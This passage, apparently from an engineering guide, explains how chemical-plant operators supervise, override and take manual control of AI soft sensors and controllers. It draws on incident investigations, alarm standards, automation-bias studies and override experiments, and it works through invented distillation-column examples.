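Poor layout can cancel the benefit of good information. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues note in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024) that overlapping display windows at Buncefield made some critical alarms hard to identify. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), the same team reports that a participant in a simulated control room mistakenly pressed the blue emergency shutdown button instead of the blue button for closing a window.

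### The false level reading at Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 did not involve AI, but it shows how a plausible reading can mislead a crew. The US Chemical Safety Board reconstructed the events in its 2007 investigation report.

The crew was restarting a distillation tower about 170 feet tall. For more than three hours, they pumped liquid into it without letting any out. The level instrument covered only about the bottom nine feet, and it calculated the level from the buoyancy of a weight in the liquid. Once the weight was fully submerged, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its height. The liquid became less dense as it warmed, so the displayed level slowly fell while the real level rose. Shortly before the explosion, the display showed about 8 feet when the liquid stood at about 158 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid and vapour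 escaped from a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The Texas City reading was convincing because it was close to what the crew expected. One high-level alarm had sounded during the night, but crews routinely filled the tower past that point during start-up. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded soon afterwards but did not. A simple test for frozen signals could have caught the fault at Buncefield, where the gauge stuck at one value, but the Texas City reading kept moving and would have passed that test.

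The control room displays contained evidence that the level reading was wrong. Liquid was flowing in and none was flowing out, so the level had to be rising. But the inflow and outflow appeared on separate screens, and the system did not calculate the difference. Operators had no reason to compare the flows unless they already suspected the level reading. Amazu and colleagues' paper on human system interfaces, which summarises the investigation, also lists outdated procedures and frequent false alarms and indications among the refinery's problems.

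A soft sensor can fail in the same way. If its inputs are unlike any in its training data, it may still estimate impurity at between 0.8% and 0.9%, and that estimate looks as trustworthy as any other.

### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm could have prompted the Texas City crew to compare the flows. But when faults are rare, most alarms are false, even those from an accurate system.

Suppose the column has one fault every 1,000 hours. A detector catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. With these invented numbers, 10,000 hours of operation look like this, counting each fault as one hour:

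| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with a fault | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Hours without a fault | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is 9.5 / 109.4, or about 9%.

Making the detector more sensitive barely helps. Even if it caught every fault, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the false alarm rate were 0.1% per hour instead of 1%, almost half of the alarms would be real. The alarm could also sound only when two independent checks agree. If each has the original error rates, together they catch about 90% of faults, and about 90% of their alarms are real. Two statistics calculated from the same thermometers would not be independent, because they would often give the same false alarm.

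A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. The operator gets about 11.5 alarms for each real fault detected. If each alarm takes 10 minutes to check, finding a fault takes just under two hours, which is worthwhile if the fault could spoil a day's product. But operators who keep finding nothing may stop checking. If they investigate only half of the alarms, the share of faults caught falls from 95% to 47.5%.

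Two widely used documents, EEMUA 191 (a guide from an association of industrial equipment users) and ISA-18.2 (a standard from the International Society of Automation), set benchmarks for how many alarms one operator should receive. Both treat a long-term average of about one alarm every 10 minutes, or roughly 150 a day, as very likely to be acceptable. ISA-18.2 sets the maximum manageable rate at about twice that. It treats more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a flood, and sets a target of less than about 1% of the time in flood.

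The column's detector raises an alarm about once every four days, so it hardly affects these averages. Fifty such detectors would add about 13 alarms a day, which is still less than a tenth of the acceptable number, but about 12 of the 13 would be false. A plant can therefore meet the recommended rates even when about nine in ten of its AI alarms are false.

ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. A warning that is correct 9% of the time may not justify an alarm. On the column, the system could show it as a lower-priority request for an extra laboratory sample and sound the audible alarm only when two independent checks agree.

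### Automation bias and complacency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. On the column, an operator might dismiss a field operator's report of an odd smell because no alarm has sounded. The operator might also accept advice to cut reflux even though a rising temperature near the top suggests that the product is getting less pure.

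Complacency means checking too little because the system has usually been right. Some of it is a sensible use of time. In an invented example, an AI proposes a setpoint every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Checking every proposal, at two minutes each, would take 9.6 hours a day. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the operator would find an error about every three and a half days. An operator with other work to do will skip most of the checks, probably including those on the wrong proposals.

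The safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In a plant, the effort needed to make a correction is easier to change than operators' attitudes. If accepting a setpoint takes one click and rejecting it takes a typed explanation, the display encourages operators to accept it.

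Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Other studies of experts on such tasks did find the bias, but it was much weaker. The survey suggests that people with no stake in the result have little reason to review the AI's advice carefully.

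But experts can also follow bad advice in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

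Like the radiologists, a column operator uses ambiguous evidence to judge something they cannot observe directly. Experience will probably protect the operator somewhat, but a plant should not rely on it alone. The radiologists also faced errors in 30% of the later cases, and an industrial AI that makes far fewer errors gives its users less reason to stay suspicious.

### Bainbridge's argument

Complacency comes partly from how engineers divide work between operators and machines, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft.

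1. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable. But designers also make mistakes, and those mistakes become part of the automatic system.
2. Designers leave the operator the tasks that they could not automate. The most important are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. People are poor at monitoring for rare events. Even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.
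4. The operator cannot easily check the computer's decisions. The plant installed the computer because it decides faster or uses more information than a person, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.
5. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. It requires more skill than routine control did, because the automatic system usually fails when something unusual is happening.
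6. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. People who control a process by hand build this picture as they work, while someone who has only been monitoring has to build it during the emergency.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training. As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less of the practice they need to handle the remaining failures.

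The fourth step fits AI models better than it fitted many controllers in 1983. An engineer can calculate a PID controller's next output on paper, but no operator can combine 20 readings the way a neural network does. An operator who doubts the soft sensor therefore has to look for other evidence.

The half-hour figure comes from laboratory tasks in which people watched a single display, so it does not transfer directly to a control room. The column's operator also answers calls, handles alarms and arranges samples. This work keeps the operator alert but takes attention away from the AI.

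The final step is a loss of situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next. Advisory mode might preserve more of this awareness because the operator enters each setpoint. Amazu and colleagues' paper on human system interfaces cites research by Endsley and Kaber in which intermediate levels of automation reduced the risk of leaving operators out of the loop. But advisory mode helps little if the operator enters every recommended number without thinking.

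### Control-room experiments with AI advice

Researchers at Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations tested these effects in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The simulation had 80 alarms, some irrelevant to the task. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff, and their average age was 25. They trained for an hour, then spent about an hour handling three faults.

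The researchers split the volunteers into four groups of 23 and added one support tool at a time. The first group had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms coloured by priority, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had AI advice. The AI diagnosed the fault using a probabilistic model built largely on the plant's physical equations, then recommended steps. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposed exact settings. The display showed a proposed setting only if it fell within a range from the first model. In one scenario, the range for the nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour and the proposal was 5.6.

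In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used data from 87 participants to compare each group with the one before it. The table gives the main statistically significant differences.

| Fault | Adding alarm priorities | Adding on-screen procedures | Adding AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Fewer alarms | Faster response | Faster reaction and recovery; fewer alarms |
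| Nitrogen supply fails | None | Fewer poor results, but also fewer excellent ones | Faster response and recovery; more accurate settings; less serious consequences |
| Cooling control fails, with an alarm flood | Fewer failures, but less accurate settings | Fewer alarms acknowledged | More alarms acknowledged |

AI advice clearly helped operators with the two simpler faults but brought almost no benefit in the alarm flood, when they most needed help. Colouring the alarms by priority appeared to help more in the flood. That result is tentative because its p-value was 0.034 and it was one of 31 tests, of which one or two would reach significance by chance. It would still make sense for a plant with too many alarms to rank them by priority before buying an AI adviser.

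*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared workload and awareness in 23 people without AI advice and 25 with it, on the same simulator and faults. It concludes that the advice reduced workload, but the evidence is weak. The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was clearly lower with AI. Average heart rate was also lower, but that difference was borderline.

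Situation awareness appeared to be lower in the AI group. When the researchers interrupted participants during each scenario to ask what was happening and what they expected next, that group scored lower. But when participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire after each scenario, there was no significant difference. People may not notice that they understand the process less well, so asking operators whether they feel informed could fail to reveal the problem. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that working through a traditional procedure takes longer but teaches the operator more about the situation.

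In their paper on lessons learnt, Amazu and colleagues report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI, and some turned to the AI only when time was short. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. Others tried to follow both the AI and the procedures, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the AI. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms.

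These experiments did not test whether operators catch wrong advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) treated the AI's settings as ideal and counted departures from them as errors. The lower awareness scores suggest that participants would have been slower to spot a bad recommendation, but they never received one. Most were also students without control-room experience, who might behave differently from experienced operators.

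Abbas and colleagues also report 95.8% accuracy for a separate model that predicted whether a participant would fail. This figure does not measure the participants' success rate or the accuracy of the AI advice. The model was a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations. It used process readings, alarm records and the participant's actions during the alarm flood. It could often forecast a failure well in advance, so a plant might use something similar to decide when an operator needs help.

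### Whether explanations help

Showing operators the reasons for an AI's output might help them judge it. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment on this with workers at a Siemens factory. They inspected electronic products with the help of an AI that could be wrong, for example because of dust or changes in the light. Some workers saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a heatmap of where on the product it had apparently found a defect.

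| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct predictions that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |

The heatmap cut the share of wrong predictions that workers missed from 13.6% to 3.1%. Workers also accepted more of the correct predictions, so the heatmap did not simply make them more suspicious.

The heatmap probably worked so well because it showed the workers where to look, and they could then check the marked spot for a defect. The column's operator cannot see the impurity, so an explanation of the soft sensor's estimate can only refer the operator to other instrument readings.

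SHAP, a common method for models of this kind, divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose the model's estimate for the column averages 0.85% and is currently 0.97%. SHAP might attribute +0.09 percentage points of the difference to a thermometer near the top, +0.04 to the feed flow and −0.01 to the pressure. If the thermometer is faulty, this directs the operator to the right instrument. If a new contaminant has made the soft sensor wrong, the explanation still correctly describes how the model reached its estimate but doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

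Such methods have produced less encouraging results than heatmaps. In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), researchers added faults to AI systems and asked people to find them. Only two participants found a fault using SHAP, and only one did using LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. The participants were not plant operators, and finding a fault in a model differs from rejecting a single bad prediction, but the result gives little support for relying on SHAP charts in a control room.

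Detailed explanations can increase trust and overreliance even when they are incorrect, according to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*. Under time pressure, they can also keep the operator focused on the AI's account of the problem, making errors harder to detect. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that incorrect explanations misled participants even when the AI's advice was correct. An operator who learns a false rule from the explanation of a good recommendation may apply it later, when the AI is switched off.

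A plant can test its AI's explanations by replaying old data with known faults and counting how many wrong estimates operators reject with and without the explanations. It should also count the correct estimates they reject, because an explanation that makes operators doubt every estimate would otherwise look like a success.

One alternative to explaining each prediction is to have operators make their own estimate first. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to form their own judgement before seeing it. The column's operator could not do this 288 times a day, but could estimate the impurity once or twice a shift before the display shows the soft sensor's value. This would also give the operator regular practice in reading the process.

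Engineers can also tell operators in advance where the AI is weak. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which explaining a specific weakness of the AI improved performance. For the column, engineers could tell operators that the soft sensor has no training data for the new supplier's feed. Operators then have a reason to ask for an extra sample when that feed arrives, even if every reading looks normal.

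## Overriding the AI and taking manual control

An operator who suspects an error can intervene in four ways, which differ in how much the AI still controls afterwards. The last column of this table shows one reasonable arrangement for the invented example, though no standard prescribes it.

| Intervention | What happens on the column | When it is appropriate | Who could authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
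| Reject one recommendation | The latest reflux setpoint does not take effect; the AI proposes another five minutes later | One output is wrong for a known, temporary reason | The operator on shift |
| Change a limit or objective | The AI keeps control but must aim for an impurity of 0.85% instead of 0.90% | The AI works, but its targets no longer suit the plant | The operator to tighten a limit; a process engineer to loosen one |
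| Switch to the fallback controller | The conventional temperature loop sets the reflux | The soft sensor or the AI is in doubt | The operator, without asking anyone |
| Take manual control | The operator sets the reflux valve directly | The fallback controller or its thermometer is also in doubt | The operator, who then tells the shift supervisor |

Under this arrangement, anyone on shift can choose to operate the plant more cautiously, but only an engineer can allow the AI to do more. An operator who had to phone for permission to switch the AI off could easily use up the 12 minutes before off-specification product reaches the sales tank. None of the four interventions lets the operator bypass the safety instrumented system.

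Rejecting a single request does little in supervised automatic mode, because the AI soon sends another. If a technician takes half an hour to recalibrate a thermometer, the operator would have to reject about six requests in a row. A timed hold, which blocks the AI's requests until the work is finished, is more reliable.

Switching to the fallback controller could make that situation worse. The fallback controls a temperature near the top of the column, where the thermometer under recalibration reads 4°C too low. Because a low temperature there indicates very pure product, the fallback would cut the reflux. The operator should hold the reflux by hand instead, but needs to know which instruments the fallback uses to recognize the problem.

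Changing a limit is risky if the operator doesn't know how strictly the controller will apply it. Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026) let an operator adjust a model predictive controller in ordinary language in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*. A language model translated each request into controller settings, which the operator approved or refused. They tested the system on a small laboratory device with two heaters. When the operator asked for a temperature between 38°C and 42°C and heater power between 20% and 70%, the power stayed within its range but the temperature briefly exceeded 42°C. The controller treated the power range as a hard limit but only penalised temperatures outside the requested range. An approval screen should therefore state whether the operator is setting a hard limit or a penalty.

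### A takeover step by step

As an example with invented figures, suppose the column is in supervised automatic mode and the AI has cut the reflux from 20.0 to 17.0 tonnes per hour (t/h) over the past 15 minutes. An alarm goes off because the temperature near the top is rising.

1. **Confirm the plant's state.** The operator checks the pressure, liquid levels and temperatures, using more than one instrument where possible, and looks to see whether the safety instrumented system has acted. At this point the operator needs to know what the column is doing, but not yet why.
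2. **Freeze or reject the AI's output.** Freezing the reflux at 17.0 t/h prevents further cuts but keeps the existing one. Here the operator rejects it and restores 20.0 t/h.
3. **Transfer control.** The operator switches the reflux to the fallback controller, checks that the display confirms the change and tells the rest of the crew. Otherwise two people may both adjust the reflux, or each may assume that the other is doing so.
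4. **Stabilise.** The operator diverts the product to the rework tank and waits for the column to respond, which takes about four minutes. Someone who keeps adding reflux during those minutes can easily add too much.
5. **Diagnose.** With the column steady, the operator compares thermometers, requests a laboratory sample and checks for a feed change. The AI stays off until an engineer has found the cause.

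Diagnosis comes last because it took five of the 14 minutes in the earlier timing example. The first three steps have to fit into the two minutes allowed for acting in that example. They probably will only if the operator has practised them and can transfer control with a single command.

Operators at some plants can already stop the AI and return to conventional control. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the AI's co-developer Yokogawa, describes one example, a distillation column in Japan. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) remain active while the AI runs.

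### Bumpless transfer

A controller that takes over can disturb the process by starting from the wrong output. Bumpless transfer prevents this by matching the incoming controller's output to the current output before the switch.

Suppose the column's fallback controller uses proportional and integral control:

reflux = *K* × (temperature − setpoint) + *I*

The error is the temperature minus its setpoint, because a warmer top needs more reflux. *K* is 2 t/h per °C, and *I* is the integral term, which builds up from past error. The controller last ran when production was low, which left *I* at 15.0 t/h. The reflux is now 20.0 t/h, and the temperature is 0.5°C above its setpoint.

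If the operator switches over without matching, the controller calculates 2 × 0.5 + 15.0 = 16.0 t/h. The reflux drops by a fifth just when the operator is trying to steady the column. If the integral term grows by 0.1 t/h per minute at this error, restoring the missing 4.0 t/h would take 40 minutes. The recovery would speed up as the column warmed, but the product would also become less pure.

With bumpless transfer, the controller uses the current reflux to set *I* to 20.0 − 1.0 = 19.0 t/h. It can also change its setpoint to the current temperature, which removes the error.

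| | No matching | Output matched | Output and setpoint matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral term at the switch | 15.0 t/h | 19.0 t/h | 20.0 t/h |
| Reflux just before | 20.0 t/h | 20.0 t/h | 20.0 t/h |
| Reflux just after | 16.0 t/h | 20.0 t/h | 20.0 t/h |
| What follows | A slow recovery from a large drop | A gradual rise, at first 0.1 t/h per minute | No change until the temperature moves |

*PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, an online teaching notebook, simulates the same problem with a heater. A person holds the power at 50% for 400 seconds and then turns on the controller. The notebook concludes that without matching, "there is no acceptable way to turn it on". It solves this by running the controller continuously, even under manual control, so that the integral term always fits the power the person has chosen. It also recommends matching the setpoint and making the transfer at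 or near a steady state. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that does the backward calculation automatically.

Engineers currently use "bumpless" in two senses, according to ISA Interchange, the International Society of Automation's blog. In the first, the setpoint matches the measurement at the moment of switching, so the output stays still until an error appears. In the second, there can already be an error, so the output starts from its present value but begins to move immediately. A buyer should ask which one a supplier offers.

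A smooth transfer can also preserve the AI's mistake. If the operator transfers control while the reflux is still at 17.0 t/h, the fallback controller starts from 17.0. If it also adopts the present temperature as its setpoint, there is no temperature error to correct by raising the reflux. The operator in the example therefore restores 20.0 t/h before the transfer, and the fallback should return to its normal temperature setpoint once the column is steady.

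When an operator hands control back to an AI that uses its own previous setpoint as an input, the AI must receive the reflux the operator chose instead. Otherwise, its forecasts will start from a setting the column never had.

### Controllers that plan around the operator

Each of these interventions gives a decision either to the operator or to a controller, but in human-in-the-loop model predictive control (MPC), the controller includes the operator's choices in its calculation. *Human-in-the-Loop* (2020), a conference abstract on work by the chemical engineers Sambit Ghosh and Wayne Bequette, describes two versions. In shared control, the operator suggests a value and the controller balances it against its own. In split control, the operator sets some variables and the controller manages the rest.

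For shared control, the controller's cost calculation includes a penalty for departing from the operator's suggestion. Suppose the controller alone would choose a reflux of 20 t/h and the operator suggests 22. In a simplified version of the method, the controller minimises:

(*u* − 20)² + *w* × (*u* − 22)²

Here *u* is the reflux, and *w* is the weight engineers give to the operator's suggestion. If *w* is 0, the controller ignores the suggestion. If *w* is 1, it sets the reflux to 21 t/h, and if *w* is 3, it sets it to 21.5 t/h.

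A compromise is sensible when both values are reasonable guesses, but it is a poor response to a fault. If the column needs 22 t/h because of a contaminant that the soft sensor cannot detect, 21 t/h may produce off-specification product. The operator therefore still needs a way to impose the full 22 t/h.

In split control, the operator might set the reflux while the controller treats it as a given and plans the steam around it. Ghosh (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop and graph theoretic aspects of a smart control room*, showed that variables could move between manual and automatic control while the process was running. The test used a simulated vinyl acetate plant, and the work was mainly for operator training.

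An operator may also act late. Suppose the column's true impurity is rising by 0.01 percentage points per minute, and the column takes four minutes to respond to more reflux. If the operator enters a recommendation immediately, the controller can make it when the impurity reaches 0.96% and still keep the impurity within 1.0%. If operators usually take 15 minutes, the controller has to make the recommendation at 0.81%, so one designed for immediate entry will repeatedly make sound recommendations too late.

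Researchers have worked on this timing problem for irrigation canals, where people travel between gates to measure water levels and adjust the flow. *Human-in-the-loop model predictive control of an irrigation canal* (van Overloop, Maestre and colleagues, 2015) presented the first version of a controller that plans the operators' routes and actions. *Predictive control of a human-in-the-loop network system considering operator comfort requirements* (Sadowska, Maestre and colleagues, 2023) extended it to plan all the operators' schedules together and to allow for changing travel times, fatigue and breaks. The extended controller chooses when each person should take measurements and move gates, and it may instruct someone to wait at a gate until water conditions are right for the change. It recalculates the plan as new measurements arrive.

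Sadowska and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of Iran's Dez canal, which has 13 sections and is more than 40 kilometres long. It met the water targets and served the operators better than earlier methods, but needed more computation. Canals suit this approach because their water levels change very slowly. In this method, the operators follow the controller's instructions, whereas Ghosh and Bequette's operators may want something different. A control room needs to allow for both delay and disagreement, since an operator may leave a recommendation unanswered for 15 minutes and then reject it.

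### Whether overrides improve results

Operators often have good reasons to override a controller. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, write that MPC can make completely inappropriate moves after a failure, or when the plant runs in conditions its designers did not consider. They also cite earlier work in which operators switched MPC off because they did not understand its moves or would have made different ones. Operators in the control room may be unable to tell a correct but unfamiliar move from a faulty one.

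The largest body of evidence on overrides comes from sales forecasting. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Software produced each forecast, and staff could then adjust it. On average the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts.

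At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments usually helped, probably because people made them only when they had solid information. Small ones made little difference or increased the error. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism. They calculate that if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by over 20 points.

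The retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, while the software was estimating the most likely sales. Their upward adjustments therefore made the forecasts look much less accurate, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. An operator who enters a cautious impurity figure to protect the customer would look inaccurate for the same reason, so a plant should record whether an override is the operator's best estimate or includes a safety margin.

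A later analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024), is less favourable to human judgement. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that forecasters' adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. It also found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, although such information is the usual reason for allowing overrides.

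In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had less history for them.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. An algorithm set a discount for each product in each country, and managers could increase it. The researchers blocked the managers' changes for a random selection of products. They also used the company's own forecasts to predict which changes would do well.

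| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32,897 products in 12 countries | About 650,000 products in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Overrides blocked | Only from the half with the worst predicted results | All |
| Effect of blocking on prices | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

The effects in the second column are for products that managers had tried to override. The 237% probably looks so large because the starting profit was small. Without the block, half of those products would have made a profit and the other half a loss.

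The second experiment is more informative because it covered both good and bad overrides. Blocking the half of overrides with better predicted results reduced profit, while blocking the rest appeared to raise profit, though that effect was not statistically significant. The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm could not detect, but they gave each product the same discount in every country. Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company should screen overrides instead of accepting or blocking them all.

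### How far this applies to a plant

A plant should be careful about copying that screening method, because it judges operators' corrections using forecasts from the algorithm they are correcting. On the column, a soft sensor that reads too low would make a justified increase in reflux look wasteful. If an override has a poor predicted result, the system could request a laboratory sample or ask the operator to confirm the override, but it should not block a move towards safer operation.

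The retail experiments also measured overrides of algorithms that were mostly working, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an algorithm fails badly. A plant might accept somewhat worse results on ordinary days if its operators prevent one serious incident, much as it accepts the cost of a shutdown system it rarely uses.

Some findings probably carry over. The car parts merchants did best where the tool had little data to learn from, so column operators may help most when a new feed arrives. Frequent small changes to the reflux are less likely to help, because operators may be reacting to random variation, as the forecasters often did.

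Direct evidence from plants is scarce. Ranjan and Kaisare noted in 2020 that few studies had measured the difficulties operators have with model predictive control, and they built a simulated plant to measure them. Control Global reports that the AI on the Japanese column ran for 35 days in 2022 without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. That suggests the AI performed well, but since the operators never took over, the trial cannot show how well they would have done so.

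A newer simulator study suggests that people in plants may override AI too little. In *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, Ung (2025) gave 20 participants an AI tool that diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant during alarm floods. When the tool was wrong, participants answered more slowly, made more mistakes and understood the situation less well. They said they trusted the tool less but continued to follow its wrong diagnoses. Ung calls for further research with experienced operators, who might behave differently.

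A plant can check some of its overrides against laboratory results. If an operator replaces the soft sensor's estimate of 0.78% with 0.90% and the laboratory then finds 0.92%, the operator's error was 0.02 percentage points and the soft sensor's was 0.14. Suppose the operators were closer than the soft sensor in 27 of 40 such cases. If the two were equally likely to be closer, the operators would do at least that well only about 2% of the time.

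Setpoint overrides are harder to judge because the plant has only one column and cannot run it at two setpoints at once, whereas Zalando could compare thousands of similar products. Engineers can still review whether the operator's stated reason was correct, but this requires good records, which people tend to neglect. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Choosing from a short menu of reasons, such as "instrument under maintenance" or "new feed", would take the operator a few seconds. The records can also help engineers improve the model later.

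### Keeping manual skills

Good automation gives operators little practice at taking over, as Bainbridge argued. Before the AI was introduced, operators at the Japanese plant adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. At that rate, they missed about 3,400 chances to practise during the 35-day trial.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how skills fade. There was almost no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If performance is normally distributed, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of newly trained people. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. An operator might therefore remember how to switch the reflux to manual but be slow to work out how much reflux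 the column needs.

These figures come from people who did not use the skill at all. A column operator who watches the AI and handles other alarms still practises part of the job, so the loss of skill may be smaller.

Simulators let operators practise faults that would be too dangerous to create on purpose. *What should I do now?* tested a virtual reality refresher with 24 trainee chemical technicians, measuring their performance three times. They made fewer errors, responded faster and handled emergency scenarios better. A second refresher, a game that 45 people played at work over three sessions, improved teamwork behaviour. Both studies were small, and the first involved trainees, whose skills may fade differently from those of experienced control room operators.

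Practice should include failures of the AI itself. A useful exercise for the column would begin with a soft sensor that drifts while every display looks normal, then require a takeover in which the fallback controller's thermometer is also faulty. Ghosh and Bequette's shared controller could help beginners, because an instructor could give a trainee's decisions more weight as the trainee improves.

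Scheduled periods without the AI give operators practice on the real column, with its slow valves and noisy instruments. The argument for them rests mainly on general evidence that unused skills fade, but a plant can easily calculate how much steam it would lose by trying them. If the AI saves 0.3 t/h of steam and each of five crews runs the column by hand for four hours a month, the plant gives up 6 tonnes of a monthly saving of about 216 tonnes, or just under 3%.

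The crew should practice manual control during steady operation and keep the alarms and the safety instrumented system active. They should run part of the session on the fallback controller, which also tests whether that controller still works with the current feed. They should run the rest fully by hand, because an operator who only switches to the fallback gets no practice at choosing the reflux.

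## Using corrections to improve the model

An override or a laboratory result corrects one output. If the soft sensor reads low because the feed has changed, it will read low again a minute later, so engineers also use corrections to change the model. The smallest change adds the same number to every estimate, and the largest retrains the whole model. Large changes can remove more kinds of error, but they need more data and do more damage when the corrections are wrong.

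### Updating the bias

In a bias update, the control system adds a constant correction, called the bias, to every estimate and adjusts it after each laboratory result:

new bias = old bias + *K* × (laboratory value − corrected prediction)

The corrected prediction is the old bias plus the soft sensor's estimate for the time of sampling. *K*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining error that each laboratory result removes. Suppose the column's soft sensor always reads 0.10 percentage points too low, *K* is 0.3 and the laboratory makes no errors.

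| Laboratory result | Error before the update | Change in bias | New bias | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.021 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

With *K* = 1, the first laboratory result would remove the whole error, but the estimate would also reproduce every laboratory error. Suppose the soft sensor is accurate, the controller holds the corrected estimate at 0.90%, and one laboratory result is 0.12 points too low. The estimate is then 0.12 points too low until the next result, so the controller cuts the reflux and the true impurity rises to 1.02%, which is over the customer's limit.

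| *K* | Left of a 0.10-point error after three results | True impurity after the bad laboratory result | Standard deviation of the residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.912% | 0.051 |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.936% | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.960% | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.020% | 0.071 |

The last column applies to a soft sensor with no lasting error, whose residuals are independent and would have a standard deviation of 0.05 without updates. Updating multiplies the variance of the residuals by 2/(2 − *K*), so a full update (*K* = 1) doubles it.

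In *Soft sensor models*, Quelhas and Pinto derive the same doubling of variance and conclude that the usual full update removes the average error but greatly increases the variance. The size of this effect depends on how long errors last. If errors at consecutive samples have a correlation of ρ, a full update multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), which reduces it whenever ρ is above 0.5. Their refinery simulation drew a new feed composition at random for each scenario, so the last correction was often wrong for the next feed. Bias updates are much better suited to a column that receives the same feed for a week.

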